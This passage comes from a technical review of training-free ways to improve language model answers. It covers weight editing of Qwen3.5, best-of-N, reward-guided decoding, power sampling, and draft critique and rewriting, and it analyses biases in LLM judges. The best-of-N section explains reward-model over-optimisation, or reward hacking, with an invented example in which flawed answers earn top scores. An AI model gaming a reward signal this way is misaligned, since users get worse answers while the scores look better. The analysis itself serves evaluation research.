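where u is the direction, with length 1. This multiplies the part of w that lies along u by −5 and leaves the rest alone. If u is (1, 0), for example, a column of (0.2, 0.5) becomes (−1.0, 0.5). The edit covers 64 columns of 1,024 numbers in each of the two layers, which makes 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the model.

| Result for Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before | After |
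|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The decoding settings were the same before and after, according to *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a Russian press report. The first two tests measure whether the model answers maths problems correctly. They involve no judge and don't show whether the model's answers to ordinary requests became more helpful.

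### A gain from finishing the answer

If an answer counts only once the model has finished it, accuracy is the product of two shares:

accuracy = share of answers finished × share of finished answers that are correct

A model that finishes 7% of its answers can't score above 7% on this measure. When Syed ran the edited model under MIT's settings, it finished 67.8% of its answers and got 76.8% of those right, for an accuracy of 52.1%. The edit could therefore raise the score a lot by making the model finish more answers, without improving its maths.

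The best evidence that the edit did little more than this comes from Syed's tests with thinking mode off. The untreated model then scored 41.0% on MATH-500, so changing that one setting achieved about four-fifths of the gain from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edited model scored 37.2% with thinking off, no better than the untreated model. On GSM8K, the untreated model scored 55.5% with thinking off.

The edit still has some value, because the edited model with thinking on does better than the original with thinking off. But it averaged almost 22,000 tokens per answer in Syed's run, and with a limit of 4,096 tokens it would have scored only 6.7%. Because a gain of this kind depends on the token limit, reports should also give the share of unfinished answers. Unfinished answers probably affect the IFEval gain too, since an answer that never ends can't stay within a word limit or close with a required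 phrase.

Syed also tested whether ordinary training could make an equally small edit. He trained 1,398 weights on the small model's own correct answers. Generating the answers took nearly an hour, and training took about seven minutes on one GPU. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, this raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to 42.9%, compared with about 19% for Astra's edit. With the full 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored higher, at 52.1% to 45.7%. Adding a larger trained edit at half strength to Astra's gave 62.2%, so the two seem to fix partly different problems. Avoiding gradients didn't save time, since Astra's successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia.

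### Does weight editing work on healthier models?

The MIT team also had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. That gain is four or five problems out of 500 and could be due to chance.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, found a similar contrast between two sizes of Qwen3.5. They ran 16 new searches with Astra as the editor. On the 0.8B model, three searches for a maths edit gained 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 points on MATH-500, so the result depends a good deal on luck. An edit aimed at IFEval raised that score from 21.4% to 58.1%. The 9B model already scored 97.7% on MATH-500 and 89.3% on IFEval. Astra's edits changed its MATH-500 score by −0.35 points and its IFEval score by +1.85 points, a gain of about five prompts.

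Repairing the small model may not require a frontier model. *Self-WSP* (2026) reports that a model raised its GSM8K score from 11.8% to 61.0% by editing its own weights, close to the 66.9% that the same researchers measured for Astra's best edit. On MATH-500, it reached only 24.7%, compared with 49.5% for Astra's edit.

These searches replace gradients with feedback from repeated trials. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude as the editor, each trial ran the original and edited weights on the same practice problems and returned their accuracy. Like much training, the method therefore needs problems with known answers, and an editor can overfit to them. In one of Hu and colleagues' searches on the 9B model, the best edit raised accuracy on the practice problems from 54.7% to 84.4% but slightly lowered the score on MATH-500. Astra went back to the original weights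 in that search and five of the other fifteen.

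## How much is gained by producing several drafts?

A model that samples its tokens at random writes a different answer each time, and some answers are better than others. Several training-free methods therefore generate multiple drafts, then select one, rewrite them or combine them. Reported gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard can exceed 20 points, but the largest come from models with more than 14 billion parameters, and controlling for answer length removes much of the gain. Each answer also takes several times the usual computation.

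### Best-of-N and the limits of a reward model

The simplest of these methods is best-of-N, which returns whichever of N complete answers a reward model scores highest. It requires generating N full answers and calling the reward model N times.

The first few drafts raise the expected best score quickly, and later ones add less. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 4 drafts is expected to score 1.03 standard deviations above average, and the best of 16 is expected to score 1.77 above. Going from 16 drafts to 64 quadruples the computation and adds only about 0.6 standard deviations.

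The quality of the answer rises more slowly than its score because the reward model makes mistakes. If quality and score had a correlation of 0.7, the reward model would pick the better of two random drafts about 75% of the time, roughly as often as the reward model in ARGS matched human judgments. The expected quality of the chosen draft would be 0.7 times its expected score, so extra drafts would still help.

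More drafts stop helping if the reward model badly overrates a certain kind of answer. For example, one draft in 100 might contain a flaw that always earns the top score, such as a confident list of invented sources, and these drafts might be 3 units below average in quality.

| Drafts | Expected score without flawed drafts | Expected quality without flawed drafts | Chance of at least one flawed draft | Expected quality with flawed drafts |
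|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 3.9% | 0.57 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 14.9% | 0.61 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.64 | 47.4% | −0.56 |

In this invented example, quality peaks at around 8 drafts. With 64, the program returns a flawed answer to almost half of prompts, and the average result is worse than a single random draft. The reward score keeps rising, so it doesn't show this decline. Researchers call this over-optimisation of the reward model, or reward hacking. A preference for long answers is a milder flaw of the same kind. It may be one reason length control lowered the Mistral-based best-of-16 system's AlpacaEval win rate by about 5 points.

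### Scoring an answer before it is finished

Best-of-N spends most of its computation on answers it discards. For a 250-token answer, best-of-16 generates 4,000 tokens and calls the reward model 16 times. ARGS scores the text during generation, calling its reward model ten times per token, or 2,500 times for an answer of the same length.

Unfinished text is harder to score, because a good answer and a bad one may begin with the same words. Controlled decoding trains another model, a value function, to predict from an unfinished answer how high the finished one will score. Weak-to-strong search instead gets its scores from two small models, one tuned and one untuned. RAIN (2023) uses no additional model. The language model evaluates its own partial answers and goes back to try another continuation if the evaluation is poor, so the result depends on how well the model can evaluate its own text.

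Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, set out the trade-off behind reward-guided decoding. The aim is a new distribution over answers that earns a high reward but stays close to the original model:

maximise: expected reward − β · KL(new ‖ original)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the original. A smaller β gives the reward more influence. The solution multiplies the original probability of each answer y by a factor that grows with its reward r(y):

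P(new)(y) = P(original)(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In an example from the paper, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user prefers the neutral response, so it has a reward of 2 and the left-leaning one has a reward of 1. With β = 1, the neutral response's share rises only from 10% to 23%. Best-of-N has a similar limit, since it can't return an answer that the model never writes. A type of answer the model gives 10% of the time has a 34% chance of appearing among 4 drafts and an 81% chance among 16.

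If the rewards are 0 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, the neutral response rises to 69%. Wang and colleagues therefore propose exaggerating the rewards. Their method gives every answer above a cut-off the same maximum reward and every answer below it zero. It sets the cut-off for each prompt from the scores of extra drafts. The maximum limits how far the distribution can move, which reduces reward hacking.

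With GPT-4 as the judge, this reward shaping had average win–tie rates above 66% against the methods it was compared with. A win–tie rate counts each tie as a full win, so a method can score above 50% without winning more often than it loses. If 32% of comparisons were ties, a win–tie rate of 66% would mean 34% wins and 34% losses.

### Power sampling

Power sampling needs no reward model, because it uses the language model's own probabilities to decide which drafts to keep. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, start from the probability p(x) of a complete answer x, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They raise it to a power α greater than 1 and rescale:

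π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

The sum covers every possible answer x′. If one answer is twice as probable as another, setting α to 4 makes it 16 times as probable as the other.

This looks like lowering the temperature, which raises the probability of each token to a power. The difference is that temperature changes each token's probability without regard to what can follow it. Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first is A with a probability of 40% or B with 60%. After A, only one continuation is possible. After B, there are three equally likely ones. A temperature of 0.5 and a power of α = 2 both square the probabilities, but with different results:

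| Complete answer | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Power sampling, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its only continuation | 40% | 31% | 57% |
| B and its first continuation | 20% | 23% | 14% |
| B and its second continuation | 20% | 23% | 14% |
| B and its third continuation | 20% | 23% | 14% |

The most probable answer begins with A. Lowering the temperature makes this answer rarer, because B is more probable at the first step. Power sampling makes it more common. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a plausible first step can lead to a range of weak solutions.

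Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, so the program approximates the distribution by repeated rewriting, with a standard algorithm called Metropolis–Hastings:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the new version x′ with the old version x and decides whether to keep the new one.
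4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The probability of keeping the new version is

A = min( 1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)] )

where q(x′ | x) is the probability that rewriting x produces x′. The sum over all answers cancels out, so the program never needs it. If the model rewrites at a temperature of 1, the ratio simplifies to (p(x′) / p(x))^(α − 1). With α = 4, the program always keeps a more probable version, and it keeps one that is half as probable 12.5% of the time.

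### Large gains in maths and code, small ones on AlpacaEval

Karan and Du set α to 4 and tested two 7B Qwen models and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. They call all three base models, although Microsoft had already tuned the Phi model. They compared these with versions trained on maths problems using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

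| Model | Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 1.61% |
| | Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 2.09% |
| | Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 2.88% |
| | GRPO training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 2.38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 7.05% |
| | Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 5.29% |
| | Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 8.59% |
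| | GRPO training | 74.0% | 56.1% | 7.62% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 14.82% |
| | Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 18.15% |
| | Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 17.65% |
| | GRPO training | 40.6% | 13.4% | 16.74% |

The gains in maths and coding are large, though a low temperature alone achieves much of them. On AlpacaEval, power sampling gains only 1.3 to 2.8 points. Without a paired analysis, each of these gains is between one and two standard errors, so none is clearly distinguishable from chance. For Phi, a low temperature did slightly better than power sampling. Karan and Du raised the temperature for rewriting to 0.5 on AlpacaEval because it improved the results. They give only one low-temperature score for each model, so it isn't clear whether a temperature of 0.5 would have done as well without rewriting.

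The coding gains depend heavily on the score of the untreated model. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher HumanEval scores for ordinary sampling from the same models, 51.8% for Phi and 64.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. In its tests, the original power sampling gained 11.0 points for Phi rather than 51.9, and 12.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B rather than 29.3. The two papers' MATH-500 scores for the untreated models are identical, so the difference may come from the coding prompt or how each program extracted code from the answers.

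A result by Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, helps to explain why the method works better on some tasks than others. For questions with a right answer, they show how the chance P of answering correctly changes as α increases:

dP/dα = P · (1 − P) · δ

Here δ is the average log-probability of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones. A higher α raises accuracy if δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative. With P at 50% and δ at −2, for example, raising α by 0.1 lowers accuracy by about 5 points. A model that has learned a lot of maths will often give correct solutions a higher probability than wrong ones. There is less reason to expect a judge to prefer its most probable reply to an open request, since a bland reply can be very probable.

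The best α also varies between questions. Xiao and colleagues compared five values of α on 20 questions from MATH-500. Choosing the best value for each question would have raised average accuracy by 17 points over a fixed α of 4, though some of that gain is luck, because they chose the best values after seeing the results.

Power sampling is slow. Karan and Du estimate that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for their average maths solution of 679 tokens. That estimate uses an approximation. A fuller formula from Azizi and colleagues is

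cost relative to ordinary sampling = 1 + M · (K + 1) / 4

where M is the number of rewriting attempts per block and K is the number of blocks. For the same solution it gives about 12. Karan and Du report no token count for AlpacaEval, but with ten attempts the formula gives a factor of 6 for an answer that fills one block, and more for longer answers.

### Faster versions of power sampling

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, avoid the rewriting by looking ahead. They prove that the power distribution gives each next token v a weight of

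p(v)^α · ζ(v)

where ζ(v) is the sum of p^α over all the ways the answer could continue after v. In the two-token example, A has one certain continuation, so ζ is 1. B has three continuations with a probability of one third each, so ζ is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. The weights are 0.16 for A and 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.12 for B, which again gives A a probability of 57%. In practice, the program estimates ζ from a few sampled continuations of the most promising tokens. Ji and colleagues report that this takes less than a tenth of the time of the original method.

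Power-SMC, the method of Azizi and colleagues, writes 64 drafts in parallel at a low temperature. It gives each draft a weight that corrects for the difference between low temperature and power sampling. In the example, 31% of the drafts would begin with A and 69% with B. Each B draft gets a third of the weight of an A draft, so A's share of the total weight is again 57%. If a few drafts have most of the weight, the program copies them and discards those with the least. At the end, it picks one draft at random in proportion to the weights.

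The table shows accuracy and running time on two models. Azizi and colleagues measured the times on MATH-500, relative to ordinary sampling.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, time | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, HumanEval | Qwen3-4B, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 1.00 | 73.6% | 46.8% | 1.00 |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 1.24 | 74.0% | 40.8% | 0.97 |
| Original power sampling | 70.6% | 28.30 | 76.2% | 45.7% | 19.34 |
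| Power-SMC | 71.5% | 1.61 | 77.8% | 50.6% | 1.55 |

Power-SMC is fast because a GPU can process 64 drafts at once, but it still generates about 64 times as many tokens as a single draft. It suits someone who runs one prompt at a time on their own GPU. On a busy server, the extra drafts would take up capacity that other users need. The comparison may also make the original method look slower than it has to be, because Azizi and colleagues calculate its overhead with blocks of 64 tokens, which require more rewriting than Karan and Du's blocks of 192.

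Qwen3-4B, which its developer had already tuned for reasoning, gains less from Power-SMC in maths and coding than the other three models. It gains the most on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where its score rises from 19.2% to 35.4%. Sampling at a low temperature reduced its HumanEval score by 6 points and its score on the maths test GSM8K from 88.1% to 86.5%. The original power sampling reduced the HumanEval score by 1.1 points, or about two problems. Azizi and colleagues suggest that strong sharpening from the first token makes this model cut its reasoning short. Power-SMC, which raises α gradually over the first 100 tokens, improved the model's scores on all four of their tests.

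Best-of-64 can also be run without a reward model, by choosing the draft to which the language model assigns the highest probability. With Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 67.0% on MATH-500 and 65.9% on HumanEval, compared with 71.5% and 78.1% for Power-SMC with the same number of drafts.

Xiao and colleagues' own method, which adjusts α for each question, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 81.4% on MATH-500. But it also takes a majority vote over several samples, each of which requires its own round of rewriting. The vote gives it an advantage over methods that return a single sample, and voting isn't possible for a request such as a travel plan, where no two answers match. On GPQA, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored lower with the adaptive method (38.9%) than with a low temperature (43.0%).

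None of these faster versions has published results on AlpacaEval or another test of general helpfulness, so the only evidence that power sampling improves ordinary answers is still Karan and Du's three small gains.

### Drafts that the model criticises and rewrites

Test-time preference optimization (TPO) goes beyond choosing a draft. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, use a reward model to find good and bad drafts, then have the language model work out how to improve on them:

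1. The model writes five drafts, and the reward model scores them.
2. The model reads the best and the worst draft and explains why one is better.
3. The model turns this explanation into suggestions for improvement.
4. The model writes five new drafts that follow the suggestions, and the reward model scores those too.
5. The program picks the best and worst of all the drafts so far and starts another round.

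After two rounds, the program returns the draft with the highest score. In one example, a user asks how to get water in the desert. The critique faults the worst draft for oversimplifying and praises the best one for describing several methods. The suggestions that follow are to include more examples and the limitations of each method.

Li and colleagues report results for models of 22 and 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B-SFT had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning.

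| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409 (22B) | 45.7% → 53.4% | 38.5% → 60.5% | 53.8% → 72.2% | 57.6% → 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 36.9% → 39.1% | 34.9% → 48.5% | 59.0% → 69.5% | 66.4% → 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | 27.8% → 33.0% | 16.8% → 40.5% | 44.1% → 69.7% | 61.8% → 71.2% |

Length explains much of the gain on AlpacaEval. The 22B model gains 22.0 points in raw win rate but only 7.7 after length control, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's gain falls from 13.6 to 2.2. This fits the desert example, where the critique leads to a fuller answer. The Arena-Hard scores appear to have no length correction, so their gains of 10 to 26 points may also be inflated. The gains in maths are better evidence that rewriting improves the content, because a longer solution gets no credit unless its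 answer is correct.

TPO also did better than best-of-N when best-of-N had more drafts to choose from. GPT-4 preferred TPO's answers, which used 15 drafts, to the best of 30 in 65.2% of comparisons and to the best of 60 in 57.5%. These figures aren't length-controlled either, and best-of-N can only choose among answers of the model's usual length.

The average reward score of the smallest model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fell with each round on HH-RLHF, a set of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has to follow instructions well before it can use written criticism. The final answer can't score lower than the best of the first five drafts, because the program keeps them all. But if the revisions are worse, the program generates three times as many drafts as best-of-5 for little improvement. The paper gives no AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard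 score for the 8B model.

### Combining several good drafts

*Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents a variation called TSAN that builds on several good drafts instead of contrasting the best with the worst. The model reads the four highest-scoring drafts, writes an analysis of their strengths and weaknesses, and combines them into a new answer. It then criticises that answer and writes four revisions, and the reward model selects the drafts for the next round. TSAN is named after self-attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of its input, but it weighs the drafts in ordinary text.

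Whether TSAN improves on TPO depends on the model and the test. With up to five rounds on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, the two methods had almost the same length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval (18.57% for TSAN, 18.28% for TPO). TPO had a higher raw win rate and did better on MATH-500, while TSAN did better on Arena-Hard v2.0 (8.5% to 6.0%). On gpt-oss 20B, TSAN did better on every test. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 61.6% to 67.9%, while TPO raised it to 63.9%.

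Mo and colleagues' results for Qwen-3-Plus, a closed model, look like over-optimisation for length. On AlpacaEval, TSAN raised the model's raw win rate from 68.38% to 71.69% but lowered its length-controlled win rate from 65.08% to 57.56%.

The reported reward score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose over the first rounds, whereas it had fallen with TPO. The proposed explanation is that comparing concrete drafts is easier for a small model than acting on abstract criticism. That is plausible, but the only evidence is a curve of scores from the same reward model that chose which drafts to keep. An independent judge or a test such as IFEval would show whether the answers themselves improved.

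Scores from the two papers aren't comparable. The untreated Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409 had a length-controlled win rate of 45.7% in Li and colleagues' tests and 15.76% in Mo and colleagues' tests. This 30-point difference is far larger than the gain from either method. The judge can't fully explain it, because the same model also scored 57.6% and 27.6%, respectively, on MATH-500, which needs no judge.

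### What one answer costs

The table estimates the work needed to produce one 192-token answer, assuming every draft is the same length. Power sampling uses blocks of 192 tokens.

| Method | Tokens generated in drafts | Other texts the model writes | Calls to a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 192 | None | None |
| Best-of-16 | 3,072 | None | 16 |
| ARGS | 192 | None | 1,920 |
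| Power sampling | About 1,150 | None | None |
| Power-SMC | About 12,300 | None | None |
| TPO, two rounds | 2,880 | 4 critiques and sets of suggestions | 15 |
| TSAN, three rounds | About 3,650 | 9 analyses, critiques and sets of suggestions | About 19 |

Best-of-N and Power-SMC can generate all their drafts at the same time. TPO and TSAN must finish each round before starting the next, so the user waits longer even if the total number of tokens is similar. They also process their earlier drafts again, which adds computation.

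Li and colleagues estimate that TPO uses 9.3 PFLOPs per prompt on a 70B model (a PFLOP is a million billion arithmetic operations). That is enough to process about 66,000 tokens, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter for each token. They put preference-tuning the same model at 72,840 PFLOPs and describe TPO's computation as less than 0.01% of that, though it is 0.013% by their own figures. The training happens only once, while TPO repeats its work for every prompt, so after about 7,800 prompts TPO has used more computation than the training would have. TSAN, which uses 11.78 PFLOPs per prompt, passes that point after about 6,200 prompts.

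A small model needs less computation for each draft, but a larger model may be a better use of the same total computation. Sixteen drafts from an 8B model take roughly as many operations as one answer from a 128B model, before counting the reward model. The 8B model needs far less memory, which is often the reason for choosing it, but a reward model reduces that advantage. One of the two reward models that Li and colleagues used has 8 billion parameters, so keeping it loaded beside an 8B language model would double the memory needed for weights.

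## How much does a win rate change with the judge?

Most of the win rates in the previous sections come from a single judge. When another judge scores the same answers, the win rate may change by anywhere from less than one point to 18 points, which is enough to change which model wins. The 18-point change occurred in a test where each judge had generated the training data for one of the two models being compared. Verdicts on individual prompts change far more often than overall win rates do.

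### Identical answers, different judges

Three studies compared judges on the same answers from small models. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 129 prompts to compare a copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 trained with DMAPO, the paper's own preference-tuning method, with copies trained in other ways. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used AlpacaEval's prompts to compare two copies of the Mistral-7B base model, one fine-tuned on answers from GPT-4o and the other on answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked a panel of three judge models against human annotators on 100 prompts. The table gives the win rate of the first model in each pair, with ties counted as half a win.

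| Answers compared | One judge | Another judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with DMAPO against SimPO training | GPT-4o: 61.7% | Claude Opus 4.7: 62.1% | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B with DMAPO against ORPO training | GPT-4o: 63.6% | Claude Opus 4.7: 63.2% | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B with DMAPO against REINFORCE++ training | GPT-4o: 65.9% | Claude Opus 4.7: 65.1% | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Panel of three models: 34.0% | Human annotators: 37.0% | 3.0 |
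| Mistral-7B trained on GPT-4o's answers against Mistral-7B trained on Gemini's | GPT-4o: 55.1% | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 36.8% | 18.3 |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 give similar win rates, and neither helped build DMAPO's training data. But judges with similar win rates can still disagree on individual prompts. In Chen and colleagues' check, the panel and the annotators chose the same answer on only 74% of prompts.

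Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured how the judge affects the total score and individual verdicts on Arena-Hard v2.0, using answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge changed the score by 0.18 points but changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 38.3% of prompts. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead lowered the score by 3.97 points and changed 35.0% of outcomes. Even rerunning GPT-4.1 with the same instructions at temperature 0 changed 21.2% of outcomes, while the score stayed within about a point. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and changes in each model's favour largely cancelled out. Yorke chose the two models to be evenly matched, so close calls were common. The share of changed outcomes would probably be lower for a small model that loses most comparisons.

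The judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. When Yorke had GPT-4.1 give only a verdict, without first writing its own answer and explaining its reasoning, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts and the score fell by 4.09 points. A paper that names its judge but not the judge's prompt therefore omits a detail that can shift the score by more than a small gain.

For a training-free method, the important figure is the difference between the win rates with and without the method. Using the same judge for both reduces how much this difference varies between judges, because a judge that gives low scores to one version will usually give low scores to the other. Using the same judge doesn't help if the method changes features that judges weight differently, such as length or tone.

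### How closely do judges match human rankings?

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, had five open models judge every pairing of 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0. They compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's human rankings, using Kendall's correlation:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

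If people rank three models A, B, C and the judge ranks them A, C, B, two pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

| Judge | Kendall correlation with the human ranking | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 75% |
| Qwen3 235B A22B | 0.429 | 71% |
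| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 71% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 67% |

Guessing would put half the pairs in the right order, so even the best of these judges is about halfway between guessing and full agreement. These figures are not directly comparable with the Spearman correlations above 0.9 that developers report for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Kendall's measure usually gives a lower number for the same two rankings, and these 22 models are closer in ability than those in a list that starts with Alpaca 7B. The prompts may also explain some of the disagreement, because many questions from Chatbot Arena's visitors are easier than Arena-Hard's.

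### Order of presentation

Order bias, or position bias, is a judge's tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers detect it by swapping the two answers and checking whether the judge still picks the same one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on 1,120 pairs of answers and found inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

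Larger models also change their verdicts when the order of the two answers is swapped. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had GPT-4o compare the answers of 15 models with GPT-4's and give a verdict without an explanation. GPT-4o contradicted itself after the swap on 58.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons and 50.7% of Arena-Hard comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from a judge that picked at random.

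Judges also differ in which position they favour. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of summaries in which the verdict depended on the order of the summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary in 794 of its 908 such cases and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases, and favoured the second summary in 68 and the first in 38.

Verdicts that change with the order of the answers seem to contain almost no information about which answer is better. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges compared pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where the better answer is known. The judges were right on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the answers didn't change the verdict, but on only 47–51% of the others, about the same as guessing.

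Randomising the order of the two answers, as AlpacaEval does, or judging both orders, as Arena-Hard does, stops order bias from favouring one model. The bias still pulls win rates towards 50%. If order alone decides half of the comparisons and a model wins 70% of the rest, its measured win rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 70% = 60%. A strongly order-biased judge can therefore make a real gain look smaller.

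Replacing AlpacaEval's retired judge with a small open model creates a further difficulty, because AlpacaEval reads the probabilities of the two labels instead of waiting for a written verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. In such cases, a result forced from the first token flipped with the order of the two answers 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge finished writing. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini began with something else on under 3% of pairs, so they suit this method better.

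### Length

Length bias is a judge's preference for longer answers beyond any extra value they have. In a recent example from Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o compared answers from the untreated Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with those from a GPT-4-0613 baseline. Llama's raw win rate was 62.2%. Controlling for length lowered it to 49.6%, or about even, without changing the answers or the verdicts.

The correction can also reverse a comparison between two methods. The same model had a raw win rate of 63.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 54.1% after DPO. With length control, the fine-tuned version scored 50.9% and the DPO version 66.4%. The fine-tuned version's answers were only 11% longer on average, but the regression uses the length of each answer, so the size of the correction can't be predicted from the average lengths. A paper should give both the raw and length-controlled win rates for the model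 with and without the method.

### Preference for a judge's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve. A high rating alone doesn't prove it, because the answers may really be better. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the win rate given by their panel, which consists of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3:

self-preference = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the panel gives them

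For example, the win rate of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 52.3% with Qwen as the judge, 50.0% with Llama as the judge, and 54.5% with the panel. Measured against the panel, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, although a comparison with Llama's judgments alone would suggest mild favouritism.

Small judges did much worse. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct rated its own answers 41.7 points higher than the panel did, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rated its own only 2.1 points higher. The 41.7-point gap may reflect poor judging more than favouritism, because a judge that guessed would give any model a win rate of about 50%, far too high for a model that should lose nearly every comparison. Tuning made a large difference at 8 billion parameters. Self-preference was 25.6 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.2 points for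 the instruct version.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from its answers. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage, and it explains why GPT-4o and Gemini disagreed so strongly about the two copies of Mistral-7B. Each judge preferred the copy trained on its own answers. The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student lies above the average of the two judges' win rates for that student:

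leakage score = ½ × [ (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05 ] = 18.4%

The first fraction is for GPT-4o's student, and the second is for Gemini's. When two students are evenly matched, the score is roughly the difference in points between the judges' win rates. The score can't show which judge is biased, because one biased judge and one fair one could produce the same disagreement. Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions, and concluded that Gemini favoured its students most, followed by GPT-4o.

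They repeated the experiment with other relationships between the judge and the student. The table gives the average score on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, always with Mistral-7B as the student.

| Link between the judge and the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers used for fine-tuning | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's own series wrote them | 8.9% |
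| A model from another series by the same developer wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge chose the preferred answers for DPO | 5.2% |
| The judge wrote four examples for the student's prompt | −2.7% |

The last row covers the only training-free method in the table, and it shows no leakage. This is reassuring for prompting methods such as URIAL, but it is a single test with one base model. Weight arithmetic is more exposed to leakage because a chat vector carries over the effects of tuning, including any that came from a judge's answers.

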